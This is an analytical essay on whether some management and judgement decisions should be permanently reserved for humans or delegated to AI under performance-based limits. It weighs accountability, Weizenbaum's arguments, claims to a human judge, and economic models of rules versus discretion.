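# Should any leadership or judgement tasks never be delegated to AI? Fixed prohibitions and case-by-case limits

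## What it means to delegate a decision to AI, and the two positions

Delegating a decision to artificial intelligence (AI) means letting an AI system make a choice that takes effect without a person approving it first. Companies have long done this with small matters, such as which card payments to block. AI now also advises on, and sometimes makes, decisions that managers and directors used to make, such as whom to hire, what to charge and whom to lend to. According to Gallup figures cited by MIT Sloan Executive Education, 69% of leaders use AI at work and 19% use it daily. Much of that use is analysis and comparison of options, which is advice and not yet delegation.

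People disagree about where delegation to AI should stop. Some believe that humans must keep certain decisions however good AI becomes, a view that dates back at least to a 1979 IBM training slide against letting computers make management decisions. Others believe that every limit should depend on AI's measured performance and change as it improves.

### Four arrangements

Suppose a business customer asks the sales manager at a pump manufacturer for a price on 200 pumps, which list at $500 each.

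If AI *informs*, it tells the manager what this customer paid last year, what the parts cost now and how busy the factory is. The manager settles on $460 and writes to the customer. If AI *recommends*, it proposes $455 and drafts the letter, but the manager must accept the proposal before the letter goes out. This is human approval, which means that a person must accept the AI's proposal before it takes effect. If AI *acts unless overridden*, the letter goes out at five o'clock at $455 unless the manager steps in. An override is a person's replacement of the choice an algorithm has made or recommended, such as changing the figure to $470 at half past four. If AI *acts alone*, it sends the customer a price within a minute, and the manager sees it in a weekly report, if at all.

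Delegation begins when AI acts unless someone overrides it. The manager sees the same figure on the same screen as when AI only recommends, but no longer has to approve a quote before it goes out. If the manager is ill or has stopped reading the messages, AI still sends every quote, whereas it would send none if it only recommended.

Engineers have developed finer scales. Sheridan and Verplank devised the best known, which has ten levels, for remote-controlled undersea work (*TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)*, 2026). A version in *Chapter 3 Automation* (2003), part of the design standard of the US aviation regulator, the FAA, runs from no assistance to acting with no human involvement. The levels in between include suggesting one option, acting if the user approves, and giving the user a limited time to veto. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025)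 uses five levels, each named after the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer.

Their main claim is that autonomy is a design decision, separate from capability. A very capable agent has little autonomy if it must consult its user before every step, while a much weaker program can run unattended on a simple job. So even if the pump firm gets a better model, its AI moves from recommending to acting alone only if someone at the firm decides it should.

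### Tasks, decisions and goals

Drafting a sales quote is a task, but committing the firm to it is a decision. AI agents (systems that take actions with software tools as well as producing text) already do the tasks around a sale. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* launch page lists filling in online forms, updating customer records and drafting summaries in email. A manager who hands over all of these tasks but still presses "send" has not delegated the decision. The manager can discard a bad draft, but once a bad quote has gone out, the customer may hold the firm to it.

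Firms can delegate a decision to AI without noticing, when they meant to delegate only a task. BBB National Programs' *Moving Responsibly at Machine Speed* describes an airline whose chatbot gave a passenger wrong advice about refunds on bereavement fares. The passenger relied on the advice and bought a full-price ticket, the airline refused the refund, and a 2024 ruling made the airline pay. The chatbot's answer cost the airline money much as a promise would have, even though answering customers' questions looks like a task.

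Some writers define delegation more broadly. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) defines it to include the transfer of responsibility and accountability as well as authority. Whoever is accountable for a decision must explain it and bear sanctions or pay compensation for it. Whether this can pass to a machine is part of the dispute, so it is better to leave accountability out of the definition than to settle the question by wording.

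Setting a goal is also different from choosing the means. "Keep this customer, and make at least 15% on the order" is a goal, and a price of $455 with delivery in March is a means. *When AI Does the Work, What Is Learning For?* (2026) relies on this distinction when it imagines AI that executes perfectly once someone has specified the goal, but has no rightful authority to decide which purposes should govern or whose interests count. In practice the distinction blurs because, as *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026) observes, agents interpret vague requests, and the vagueness gives them more discretion. A manager who types "get us the best deal you can" unintentionally delegates part of the goal, because the agent has to decide whether "best" means this quarter's margin or the next ten years of orders.

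### The two positions

A fixed prohibition, or bright-line rule, bars AI from making a named kind of decision, regardless of its measured performance. That makes it a reserved decision, which only a person may make under a law or a firm's policy. A case-by-case limit applies to a particular decision and a particular system, and whoever sets it relies on evidence of performance and revises it as the evidence changes. The FAA standard has a rule of each general type. Under the first, which depends on the kind of task, automation should go no further than suggesting an option when a task involves more uncertainty and risk. Under the second, which depends on performance, designers should automate only what machines do well.

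Joseph Weizenbaum, the computer scientist who wrote the early chatbot ELIZA, made one of the strongest cases for prohibition. He granted that computers can make judicial decisions and psychiatric judgements, but *Judging Computation* quotes him as saying that they "ought not be given such tasks", even where they might arrive at "correct" answers. *The Limits of Computation* likewise presents his 1976 book as an argument about what people ought to ask of computers. Because he concedes that computers are able to do these tasks, no test result can refute his argument. Applied to a company, the argument might be that an employee who loses a job is owed a decision by somebody who can answer for it, even if a machine has a better record of choosing whom to dismiss.

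The argument for case-by-case limits is that when AI makes the better decision, prohibiting its use leaves somebody with a worse one. Will Conaway, a consultant quoted in Senior Executive's *How to Balance Human Judgment and AI Decision-Making* (2026), would set AI's authority by comparing error rates. If 2% of the loans AI approves default, against 5% for human underwriters, he would give the AI more authority, and scale it back when performance slips.

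History also supports the case-by-case position, because a prohibition based on what machines cannot do relies on a forecast, and such forecasts have a poor record. In *What will remain for people to do*, the economist Daniel Susskind recalls that economists used to think machines could not do "non-routine" work, which relies on knowledge people struggle to put into words. Medical diagnosis was a standard example, but systems can now diagnose some conditions as accurately as doctors by matching patterns across thousands of cases, without copying a doctor's judgement.

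Conaway's loan figures are weaker evidence than they look, though, because a default rate counts only approved loans. An AI could reach 2% by rejecting many applicants who would have repaid, and the default rate would not include those mistakes. How well evidence can guide a change to a limit therefore depends on what people choose to measure.

Few practitioners hold only one of the two positions. Conaway also wants humans to stay involved in credit approvals because these affect people's livelihoods, which is in tension with his advice on loans. Markus Kopko, another of the experts in Senior Executive, says that the boundary depends on reversibility, stakes and speed, but he also gives an absolute rule: "Never reach full autonomy where AI sets its own goals."

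### What a prohibition rests on

People who hold the two positions often fail to address each other's arguments because prohibitions have different grounds. One possible ground is that AI does the task worse than a person would, which no longer applies once AI improves enough. Another is that a person must be accountable for the decision, however well AI performs.

People often give both kinds of reason at once. *Decision-Making Beyond AI*, advice to executives from the business school UNC Kenan-Flagler, says that firms cannot leave hiring, compliance or crisis response entirely to automated systems, and that humans should make the final call. One reason it gives is that such cases need empathy, cultural intelligence and moral reasoning, "which AI is not capable of". A better system could make that claim about ability false. The other is that employees and customers look to executives to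 uphold values as well as outcomes, and this would hold even if the system were very good. A firm that adopts the rule without saying which reason it relies on will not know later whether the rule is still justified.

One way to tell the grounds for objecting apart is to ask whether an objection would still hold if the AI performed perfectly, or at least as well as the best person available. *When AI Does the Work, What Is Learning For?* assumes the AI's execution is flawless for this purpose. *Position: We Need Practical AI Alignment Methods to Mirror Human Reasoning* (2026) uses the same test in survey questions, which tell people that several AI systems are equally accurate and ask whether they would still prefer one that reasons as humans do, for instance in choosing a missile's target.

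Susskind distinguishes between outcome and process. Some people simply prefer a human process, just as they still like watching humans play chess long after computers became better players. He thinks a large enough gain in results may outweigh that preference. Others believe a person *ought* to do the task, and that belief survives better AI only if it doesn't depend on results. For example, some scholars want a human in the loop so that somebody can explain the decision. This objection is about performance rather than principle, because a doctor who is pressed on a diagnosis may end up appealing to instinct, and AI may come to give the clearer explanation.

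Concern about accountability can also turn out to be concern about performance. *Accountability Asymmetry and Structural Trust in Autonomous AI Systems* (2026) points out that human operators know their own future depends on what they do now, which steadies their choices before anything goes wrong. The consequences of an AI system's choices fall on other people, not on the system. If that is why accountability matters, the ground is still performance, since a system that was reliably careful for some other reason would do just as well. Accountability is an independent ground only if the person affected has a claim to an answer from someone, whether or not the prospect of answering makes anyone more careful.

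In practice, a performance ground lapses only when someone can *show* that AI is better, which takes more than AI being better. The other grounds are not permanent either, since tastes change and a legislature can decide who is accountable for what.

### Bounded delegation

Bounded delegation is a middle option between keeping a decision and giving it away, in which AI decides freely within set limits. The pump firm might let AI quote any price from $440 to $500 on orders below $100,000, and send everything else to the manager. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026) describes a technical version in which a named owner authorises an agent to trade up to $50,000 between two set times, after which the authority expires.

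The ten-level scale does not fit well when a manager sets a range and the AI acts alone within it, because the manager has already decided a good deal by setting the range. Shneiderman (2020), in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence*, objects to single scales for much the same reason, arguing that they imply more automation must mean less human control, when good design can provide a lot of both.

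Both camps can accept bounded delegation, which is part of its appeal. A firm can forbid AI to set the price floor and ceiling, and can widen the gap between them as results come in. The weakness is that decisions within the limits can still do harm when there are many of them. One quote of $440 may be harmless, but a thousand in a month can teach customers never to pay more, so the firm would also need a limit on the total.

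### What AI agents can do in late 2026

An AI agent can now do every step of the pump quote, from reading the enquiry to sending the price. Mollick (2026), in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, judges Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 "almost" as good as most human experts at most intellectual work on a computer, though its gaps are uneven and hard to describe.

Models look less capable in tests on real work. The research group Epoch AI tests them on jobs its own staff do, such as graphic design and planning research projects, and marks them by the standards it expects of people. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report in *We tried to automate Epoch* that the leading models in October scored 65% on average. In November, Hong (2026) tested six models, including the two newest leading ones, and found that none met Epoch's standard for an employee (*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*).

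The gaps seem to be widest where judgement matters most. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), written for the evaluation group METR, finds that capabilities are also becoming harder to measure. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Progress has been quickest in coding and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer. Many management decisions can't be checked that way. The pump firm, for example, won't learn whether $455 was a good price until it sees whether the customer comes back next year.

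### Which evidence bears on which ground

Whether a prohibition based on performance is justified depends on how AI's decisions compare with those of the people who now make them. The comparison must cover the same decisions and last long enough for the results to appear. Companies' records of prices and profits can provide this evidence. Tests can too, if they capture expert judgement, meaning the choices that experienced people make partly from knowledge nobody has written down.

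Figures of that kind don't affect the case for a prohibition based on accountability. Arguments of principle do, and so does existing law, which determines who must currently answer for a decision. Surveys that hold accuracy equal can show how many people share the principle, but not whether they are right. Experiments can help by testing whether the person who approves a decision really makes it. If managers accept whatever figure the screen shows them, a rule requiring their approval gives the customer someone to blame but doesn't ensure that a human has judged the case.

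## Arguments that some decisions must stay human however good AI becomes

A prohibition that holds however good AI becomes needs a reason other than AI's error rate. Writers have offered four: machines cannot be accountable, some work demands human understanding, people have a claim to a human judge, and leadership depends on promises and apologies that only a person can make.

These arguments might support a ban on delegation, but they might also support letting AI decide if the firm names in advance a person who answers for the results. Under a ban, the sales manager at the pump manufacturer has to approve every quote. If the firm only names the manager as responsible, AI can send quotes while the manager is on holiday, but the manager answers for the bad ones.

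### Accountability and the IBM slide

The best-known argument is that "A computer can never be held accountable" and therefore "must never make a management decision". The words come from one page of a training document, which people cite as IBM's view in 1979. *A computer can never be held accountable* (Willison, 2025) traces the image of the page to a February 2017 tweet, whose author dated it to an internal IBM training. The paper had reportedly turned up among a father's work documents, and a flood destroyed it in 2019. IBM's corporate archives searched for the presentation several times without finding it, though branch offices often produced material that nobody archived. *AI decision-making* (Bonderud), on IBM's own website, credits the line to an "IBM Training Manual, 1979". Nobody seems to know who wrote the page or whether it reflected company policy, so the argument can't rely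 on IBM's authority.

Written out in full, it runs:

1. Whoever makes a management decision must be accountable for it.
2. A computer cannot be accountable.
3. Therefore a computer must not make management decisions.

The slide leaves out the first premise, that whoever makes a management decision must be accountable for it. This is the weakest part of the argument, because organisations often hold one party accountable for what another decides. A haulage company pays for accidents its drivers cause, and the airline whose chatbot gave wrong advice about refunds had to pay the passenger. It is more plausible that *someone* must be accountable for every management decision, but that supports only a duty to name someone. To justify a ban, one must show that accountability serves its purposes only when a human decides. Those purposes include compensating people for harm, deterring further harm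 and providing an explanation.

People can be compensated for harm even if no human made the decision, as long as somebody has the money to pay, and a firm usually has more than its managers do. In the 1990s Helen Nissenbaum, a scholar of computer ethics, proposed making software developers strictly liable, so that they would pay for harm their products caused even if they had done nothing wrong. The philosopher Trystan Goetze recounts the proposal in *Responsibility and Automated Decision-Making*, on the Blog of the APA, and adds that many countries still regulate computing products weakly. This weakness is a reason to change liability law, whether humans or AI make the decisions.

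Deterrence looks harder, because fines and prison sentences don't frighten a program. Andy Masley, in *It's much easier to hold computers accountable*, replies that punishment is only a clumsy way to improve behaviour, and that computers can be improved more directly. A company can record everything its system does, rewrite the system and replace every copy at once. It could not decently do any of this to its employees. His main example is a cat that one of Waymo's driverless cars ran over in San Francisco. He loosely estimates that human drivers run over 75 to 150 times as many animals in the same distance, and many drive off before anyone reads the number plate. Waymo's cars carry cameras and the company's name, so people know whom to complain to, and bad publicity costs the company money.

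In this example Waymo, not the car, answers for the cat, so Masley hasn't shown that a computer can be accountable in the slide's sense. But his example does show that computers may not need to be accountable if the company running them has both the means and the motive to correct them.

Some companies lack a motive to correct their AI's mistakes. If a health insurer's software rejects too many valid claims, for example, each wrongful rejection saves the insurer money. If the insurer announces a fix, patients can't easily check whether it worked, because each patient sees only their own rejection and not the pattern. An insurer that relied on doctors to reject claims would need their cooperation, and a doctor who could lose their licence might refuse.

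So a human decider can sometimes deter harm that holding the firm responsible would not. But this depends on the doctors knowing enough about each claim to object, and being willing to. Outside audits of the software, with penalties for the executive who deployed it, might work as well or better. Where there are no such audits, it is reasonable to leave rejections to doctors until enforcement improves, but this does not justify permanently barring AI from making them.

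Explaining decisions comes closest to needing a human. Goetze points out in the Blog of the APA that a loan applicant who meets a financial adviser can ask for reasons, dispute them and complain to a supervisor. She can also mention that she is a student, which may qualify her for a special offer, while a program with no field for that fact can't consider it. Language models remove this obstacle because an applicant can type anything to them, but her message may still change nothing if the system has no authority to depart from her credit score.

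Another problem, raised by a reader commenting on Masley's essay, is that an AI's explanation of its decision may be a plausible story with no connection to the computation behind it. A driver explaining why he hit a cat may misremember, but his account has some basis in thoughts he had.

However, an accurate history of the decision matters less to someone who has lost a job than whether there are good reasons for it, and whether a person will reverse it if there aren't. A manager who didn't make the original decision can still review the file and either give good reasons for it or reverse it. Goetze says firms should replace any system whose decisions nobody can explain.

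Even when a person is named as responsible, it may be unfair to blame them. On a common philosophical view, people are responsible for something only if they controlled the actions that caused it and could have known what they were doing. *When Thinking Machines Break the Law* (Schneier, 2015) describes a shopping bot that bought jeans, trainers, ten ecstasy tablets and a fake Hungarian passport. Traditionally, the person controlling a machine is responsible for what it does, but that link weakens as machines become more autonomous. If nobody controlled or foresaw the purchase, and dozens of people each contributed a little to the system, there may be no one to blame. Computer ethicists call this the responsibility gap.

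Goetze's solution draws on how we treat parents. We expect them to apologise for what their child did, explain it and put it right, even when they neither controlled nor foresaw it. Goetze argues that developers and firms owe the same for their systems. A simpler answer also applies in most companies, because somebody chose to let the system act alone. The pump firm's sales manager, for example, doesn't control each quote the AI sends, but decides whether it can send prices or only recommend them, and knows that some quotes will be wrong.

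The accountability argument therefore supports requiring firms to name a responsible person, not banning delegation to AI. In *Why Leaders Need to Know What Machines Can't Do*, Colvin (2016) expects societies to keep demanding that people answer for decisions even when technology recommends them, and this requirement would also meet that demand. But the named person needs the authority to stop the system and enough time to inspect it, or the firm has only appointed someone to take the blame.

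### Weizenbaum and work that demands understanding

Joseph Weizenbaum's *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976) concerns tasks that people ought to keep even if computers can do them. The Stanford computer scientist Bruce Buchanan (1976), in *Review of Joseph Weizenbaum's Computer Power and Human Reason*, condensed its main theme into an argument that goes roughly as follows:

1. It is wrong to treat people as less than whole persons.
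2. Computers can never fully understand human problems, because they must ignore the parts of human experience that language can't describe.
3. Therefore it is wrong to give computers tasks that require understanding of human problems and empathy for them.

Weizenbaum distinguished between deciding and choosing. The Social Science Research Council's *Computer Power and Human Reason* summarises his book as saying that deciding is calculation, which somebody can eventually program, while choosing is a product of judgement. In *A Response to John McCarthy*, Weizenbaum (1976) repeated that he saw no limit in principle to how intelligent a computer could become. But he thought its intelligence would always be alien to ours in some human affairs, because a computer learns about the world differently from a human being.

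Herbert Simon, a founder of AI research who also studied how organisations make decisions, had divided decisions differently, by whether a firm has a routine for making them. His *The New Science of Management Decision* (1960) called those with a routine "programmed", such as reordering stock, and those without one "nonprogrammed", such as whether to enter a new market. He expected computers to take on more nonprogrammed decisions as researchers learned how people solve unfamiliar problems. On this view, what machines can do in management depends on the state of research, and no type of decision stays human permanently.

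In *Review of Joseph Weizenbaum's Computer Power and Human Reason*, the geneticist Joshua Lederberg recalled predictions from the early 1950s that computers would soon translate Russian well, beat chess masters and perhaps take over many of the higher functions of management. Writing in the mid-1970s, he called these predictions simply wrong. Computers can now do the translation and win at chess, so those two forecasts were wrong only about the timing. Weizenbaum himself had warned against arguing from present ignorance that computers will never do something.

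John McCarthy, who coined the term "artificial intelligence", wrote a hostile review of Weizenbaum's book. By Weizenbaum's account, McCarthy argued that computers should not do a task if nobody should do it, and saw no good objection to psychotherapy by machine if it cured people. If McCarthy is right, almost no task that is acceptable for a person is wrong for a machine that does it equally well. Weizenbaum answered that prefrontal lobotomy also "cures" certain mental disorders, but harms patients in doing so. He feared that a machine's patients would come to see themselves as mere objects, much as he thought many surgeons came to see everyone as objects after years of cutting and sewing.

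The lobotomy comparison is a good one, but anyone who uses it concedes a point to McCarthy. If therapy by machine is wrong because it damages how patients see themselves, researchers could study patients to find out whether it does. Lederberg wanted to know whether people who talked to ELIZA, Weizenbaum's chatbot, were really confused, or whether many found it useful while knowing that they were at best talking to themselves. He regarded any complex program as an experiment that only experience could validate. Weizenbaum also believed that such therapy would change our image of what it means to be human and greatly harm human culture. This claim is much harder to test, and he acknowledged that people might disagree with it.

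His most quoted passage makes two claims with different consequences for a prohibition. The first is that when computers reach "correct" judicial or psychiatric decisions, they do so "always and necessarily on bases no human being should be willing to accept". If that is true, the objection holds however well computers perform. The second, a few lines later in the extract in *Judging Computation*, is that people should not yet give computers tasks that demand wisdom, because nobody knows how to make a computer wise. This is closer to a case-by-case limit, because it would lapse if somebody built a wise computer.

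Buchanan's best objection is to the first premise. We sometimes want to treat people as anonymous, as in voting or when a firm removes names from job applications to be fair. Weizenbaum gives no rule for when partial treatment is wrong. He appeals instead to an "inner voice", but as Buchanan remarks, we can't know what another person's conscience tells them. Taken to an extreme, the argument implies that the worst human decision-maker is preferable to the best program. Buchanan would rather have competent managers who understand the basis of a program's decisions and are able and willing to override them.

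Lederberg was mostly critical of the book, but he found persuasive its argument that compassion and judgement may require the lifelong experience of having been human, "of having shared love". But he said we must be equally sure that the people we trust for ethical leadership have earned that trust on the same grounds. A ban on machines would therefore do little for an employee whose human manager is callous.

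Most management decisions, such as pricing 200 pumps, don't require empathy, so Weizenbaum's argument supports neither a ban nor a duty to name someone for them. The argument is stronger where people want human understanding, as in therapy or when an employee tells a manager about a breakdown. It would support a ban there, but only for those who agree that a machine can never understand.

### The claim to a human judge

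Suppose a warehouse worker loses her job for missing six shifts. AI made the decision. It had her attendance right, applied the firm's rules correctly and reached the same answer as the firm's best manager would have. Some people would say that the firm has still wronged her, for the following reason:

1. When a decision judges someone's conduct, it should come from someone who can hear her side and recognise her as a person.
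2. A machine can process what she says, but it can't recognise her as a person.
3. Therefore she has a claim to a human decision, however accurate the machine is.

*Can/Should Computers Replace Judges*, a law article posted in 2024 but written much earlier, imagines an algorithm for all the rules, principles and policies in statutes, constitutions and precedents. A computer could then decide even the hardest cases according to existing law. The article asks what people would lose or gain if computers replaced human judges. Because the computer's verdicts would be correct, the thought experiment separates the argument for keeping some decisions human from worries about mistakes.

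One possible answer is an encounter with another person. In *Intentional leadership in the age of AI*, the leadership writer Emmanuel Gobillot takes this idea from the philosopher Emmanuel Levinas, for whom ethics begins when we confront the needs of others. Gobillot concludes that no decision should be so automated that it "erases the human it affects". In the warehouse example, a manager would have to sit across from the worker and hear that she missed the shifts because her father was dying.

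In *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020), the law professor Aziz Huq considers four possible grounds for a general right to a human decision: accuracy, people's interest in taking part and receiving reasons, the need for reasoned and individual treatment, and harm to others. He finds that none of them justifies such a right. He would usually favour a right, enforceable in court, to a *well-calibrated* machine decision. Predictions are well calibrated if they match what happens, so that about 20 in every 100 people given a 20% risk of doing something go on to do it. Huq writes mainly about decisions by the state, which usually owes people stricter fairness than a private employer does, so his doubts probably apply to companies too.

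Human decisions often don't provide the encounter either. A manager with forty dismissals to finish by Friday may sign the letters without reading the workers' explanations. Even Goetze, who is wary of automated decisions, accepts in the Blog of the APA that a simple loan decision based on a credit score could be essentially the same whether a person or a computer makes it. If a dismissed worker needs a hearing, the firm can hold one after AI makes the first decision, as laws that give people a right to human review allow. But she may go without pay while she waits.

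Some people might prefer a machine's judgement, such as a worker whose manager dislikes people from her country. If she can give up her right to a human decision, that right doesn't justify a flat ban. When stock markets fell in early 2016, customers of the financial firm USAA who normally dealt with it online began telephoning, although it had no new advice for them. Colvin takes this as a sign that people want a human when a decision is emotional. The calls show a preference, which USAA could satisfy by answering the phone, but they don't establish a moral claim. Employees are in a weaker position than customers because they may worry that asking for a human will make them seem difficult. That is a reason to make human decisions standard in dismissals, so that nobody has to request one.

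If the argument succeeds, naming a responsible person is not enough, and someone with the power to stop the worker's dismissal should hear her before it takes effect. This amounts to a ban on delegating that decision to AI unless she chooses to have AI make it. The ban would cover only decisions that involve judging an individual, since a business customer has no comparable claim to have a person set its price. Anyone who shares Huq's doubts will reject even this limited ban.

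### Leadership as a relation between people

Leaders make promises, apologise and ask people to trust them. Some people think that these acts are worthless unless they come from a person:

1. A promise counts only if it comes from someone who can be bound by it, and an apology only if it comes from someone who can regret what happened.
2. AI can't be bound by a promise or regret anything.
3. Therefore leaders can't delegate their promises and apologies to AI, or the trust that depends on them.

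Gobillot goes further and writes that AI "can never exert effective leadership". He argues that human judgement draws on awareness, the body and cultural context, whereas AI finds patterns in data and produces likely responses. He offers no data, and the word "effective" makes this a claim about performance, so he would have to give it up if employees under an AI manager worked better and stayed longer. Such results would not undermine his separate demand that someone remain personally responsible for decisions made in the organisation's name.

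In *The Wade Test* (2024), Prithwiraj Choudhury of Harvard Business School and two colleagues tested whether employees value a leader's words less when they think AI wrote them. They trained a bot on past communications by Wade Foster, the chief executive of the software company Zapier, and asked Zapier's employees to judge whether answers to questions came from Foster or the bot. The employees were right 59% of the time, compared with 50% expected from guessing. They also rated answers less helpful when they believed AI had written them, whether or not it had.

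This early result fits the view that employees respond to who they think wrote a message as well as to what it says. But the ratings alone can't rule out the possibility that employees guessed a machine had written an answer because they found it unhelpful. The study also measured helpfulness rather than trust, and it tested answers to questions rather than promises or apologies. Models have improved a great deal since 2024, so employees would probably find it harder to spot the bot now. A chief executive could then get better ratings by letting employees believe he had written the bot's messages himself, which would be a poor foundation for trust.

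The best reply is that firms already make promises through other people. If the pump firm's AI promises delivery in March, the customer can hold the firm to it, just as if a clerk had written the letter. Chief executives read out speeches that somebody else wrote, and their promises count because they adopt the words. So a promise must bind someone, but a human doesn't have to write it.

Apologies are harder to delegate. If AI sends a letter of regret to everyone who worked at a closed factory, and nobody at the firm knows about it, then no one has apologised, however well written the letter is. AI can draft the letter, but a person has to read it and mean it. In the Blog of the APA essay, Goetze asks developers and firms to apologise for their systems' mistakes, and that request makes sense only if people do the apologising.

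Colvin also argues that technology might work out the best arrangement for a whole firm, but that the arrangement will fail if the people in the firm can't agree to carry it out. Marketing has to get along with sales, and management with labour, which partly means trusting the other side to keep its word. This is a weaker reason for a ban than the argument about apologies, because people might come to accept settlements that AI proposes, and firms can test whether they do.

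The argument supports a ban on delegating apologies, personal promises and other acts that matter because a particular person performs them, but not on delegating the decisions behind those acts. As far as this argument goes, AI could choose which factory to close, but the chief executive would still have to face the workers.

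## Economic theory of fixed rules and adjustable limits

If AI may choose which factory to close, somebody must still tell it how much a lost job matters compared with a saved dollar. In *Prediction Machines* (2018), the economists Ajay Agrawal, Joshua Gans and Avi Goldfarb call this *judgement*, which means deciding what each possible outcome is worth, and they treat it as a separate part of every decision. They use *prediction* to mean supplying information the decision-maker lacks, such as how likely a customer is to accept a price, and they argue that AI makes it cheap.

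Decisions that need a lot of judgement may have to stay with people if only people can supply it. But if people can write their judgement down, AI can apply it, and how far to delegate then depends on costs.

### Writing judgement down

Suppose each pump in the 200-pump order costs $380 to make. AI predicts that the customer has a 70% chance of accepting a price of $480 and an 80% chance of accepting $455. On this order alone, the higher price earns $14,000 on average and the lower one earns $12,000. But a customer who rejects the price may not come back. If the manager thinks losing this customer would cost the firm $50,000 in later business, the higher price loses $1,000 on average and the lower one makes $2,000. Both calculations use the same predictions and differ only in the manager's judgement of what losing the customer would cost. The two prices earn the same on average if that cost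 is $20,000.

A manager who can enter $50,000 as a customer's value has made the judgement herself and delegated its application to the system. AI might instead infer the figure from the discounts she gave in the past. Then nobody has decided what the customer is worth, and the system will copy her mistakes as well as her good decisions.

Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb expect judgement to become more valuable as prediction gets cheaper. They also think judgement is harder to specify in advance when a decision has many possible outcomes. Much of the difficulty lies in exceptions. *Why Organizational Rules Fail AI* (Li and Zhao, 2026) gives the example of a customer service rule to sympathise with upset customers before discussing a solution. One customer keeps asking how much her refund will be, and each expression of sympathy makes her angrier. Experienced staff would know to give her the figure,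 but the written rule doesn't mention such cases.

Li and Zhao suggest recording a real failure next to each rule and working out which fact would have distinguished the two cases. In this example, the fact is whether the customer wants sympathy or a number. When AI can't establish that fact, it passes the case to a person, along with a specific question. This is more useful than an instruction to "escalate complex cases", which leaves people guessing what counts as complex.

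Li and Zhao also give a way to estimate how complete the written rules are. If a firm handles *T* cases in a row without meeting a new kind of consideration, it can be 95% confident that the chance of meeting one in the next case is below about 3/*T*. After 300 such cases, this upper limit is about 1%. The calculation assumes that future cases resemble past ones and that staff report what goes wrong. Employees may stop reporting failures if each one goes into a permanent record with their name on it, and the rules would then look complete when they aren't. Li and Zhao illustrate their method with worked examples but have not tested it in a firm.

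How much of their judgement people can write down depends on the decision. The pump firm could probably write down the judgement behind most of its quotes. A board closing a factory might not know how it weighs jobs against money until it has argued about the actual options.

### When delegation pays

Once a firm has put a value on each outcome, it can compare the cost of deciding by human and by AI. Let *h* be the human error rate, *a* the AI error rate, *L* the loss from each error and *c* the cost of a person's time per decision. Assume that running the AI costs almost nothing. A human decision then costs *c* + *hL* on average, and an AI decision costs *aL*. The firm should delegate when

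(*a* − *h*) × *L* < *c*

or, in words, when the AI's extra errors cost less than the human's time.

Suppose a human errs in 5% of decisions and costs $50 per decision. If an error costs $10,000, the human's average cost per decision, including errors, is $550, and the firm should delegate to any AI that errs less than 5.5% of the time. If an error costs $1 million, that average is $50,050, and the AI may err only 0.005 percentage points more often than the human. That is one extra error in 20,000 decisions, a difference few firms have enough cases to detect.

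As the stakes rise, the firm can accept less and less excess error from the AI compared with people, but it never needs the AI to be better than they are. An AI that makes fewer errors than people therefore passes the test at any stakes, and higher stakes make prohibiting it more expensive. If the AI errs 4% of the time, keeping the million-dollar decision for people costs an extra $10,050 each time. In this model, high stakes alone never justify a permanent ban, although they are the reason people most often give for one.

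The firm has to compare expected losses, not just how often the AI and the human err, because a few disastrous errors can outweigh a low error rate. An AI that errs on only 3% of decisions but loses $20,000 per error costs an average of $600 per decision, which is more than the human's $550.

The model also supports judging each kind of decision separately. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (Herrmann, Qian and colleagues, 2025) proves that it is rational to let an AI make every possible decision only under very strict conditions. Roughly, these require that anyone who learned the AI's beliefs and goals would then share its preferences. Delegating a particular kind of decision requires much less.

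They illustrate this with bets on rain. Suppose a bet costs 50 cents and pays a dollar if it rains, and a person thinks there is a 50% chance of rain. An AI puts the chance at 60% on days when it does rain and at 40% on days when it doesn't. Its forecasts are far too uncertain, but it takes the bet on exactly the right days, so letting it choose earns 25 cents a day on average, while the person choosing alone would average nothing. Delegation can also be worthwhile when the AI's aims differ somewhat from the person's, if it is accurate enough.

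Herrmann and colleagues add that a capable AI may face different decisions from the ones people faced. A pump firm whose AI answers every enquiry within a minute may attract buyers who are shopping around on price alone. The manager's old error rate came from different customers, so it is a poor benchmark for the AI.

### What could make a fixed rule better

The inequality assumes that somebody knows both error rates and judges them honestly. It also assumes the firm bears the losses and can change its decision at no cost. A fixed rule can do better when these assumptions fail.

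In *Rules Versus Standards* (1992), the law professor Louis Kaplow compares legal rules, whose content is settled in advance (such as a speed limit), with standards, which leave the details to whoever applies them (such as "drive reasonably"). Rules cost more to write, but standards cost more each time somebody applies them. For example, if defining exactly which refunds AI may grant takes $30,000 of meetings and legal advice, and assessing one refund on its merits takes $100 of a manager's time, the rule is cheaper once there are more than 300 refunds.

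Kaplow's argument favours fixed rules for frequent, similar decisions. Yet people mostly want prohibitions for rare and important decisions, such as closing a factory, where a detailed rule may never be worth the effort of writing it. A blunt rule such as "AI may not dismiss anyone" is quick to write and easy to follow, but it also covers cases in which AI would do better. The argument also does not favour prohibition as such, because a clear rule can just as easily permit AI to approve any refund below $200.

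Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott, in *Rules Rather than Discretion* (1977), give a reason to keep a rule even when breaking it would be better at the time. They argue that people act on what they expect a policymaker to do. Suppose a government wants nobody to build on a flood plain, so that it won't have to pay for dams. If it decides case by case, it will protect any houses already there, and builders who foresee this will build. If the government could bind itself never to build the dams, and people believed it, they would not build houses there.

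A bank might face the same problem with its staff. It wants young employees to spend years learning to assess large loans so that somebody can check the AI. In return, it promises that they will eventually make those decisions. But once they have trained, it will be cheaper to let AI decide. The employees expect this and learn something else. If the bank could bind itself to have people decide some large loans, it might get the experts it needs, even if AI would have done slightly better on each of those loans.

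This is the best economic argument for a prohibition that holds however good AI becomes, but it works only if people's expectations matter and the promise is binding. A board can repeal a company policy at its next meeting, but a union contract or a law is harder to escape. Binding a firm also stops it from responding to events. Fagan (2026), in *Autonomous AI and Ownership Rules*, describes a manager with orders to buy raw materials at a set price, who can't pay less when the market price falls. With more discretion, the manager could also respond to rumours that a supplier was in trouble.

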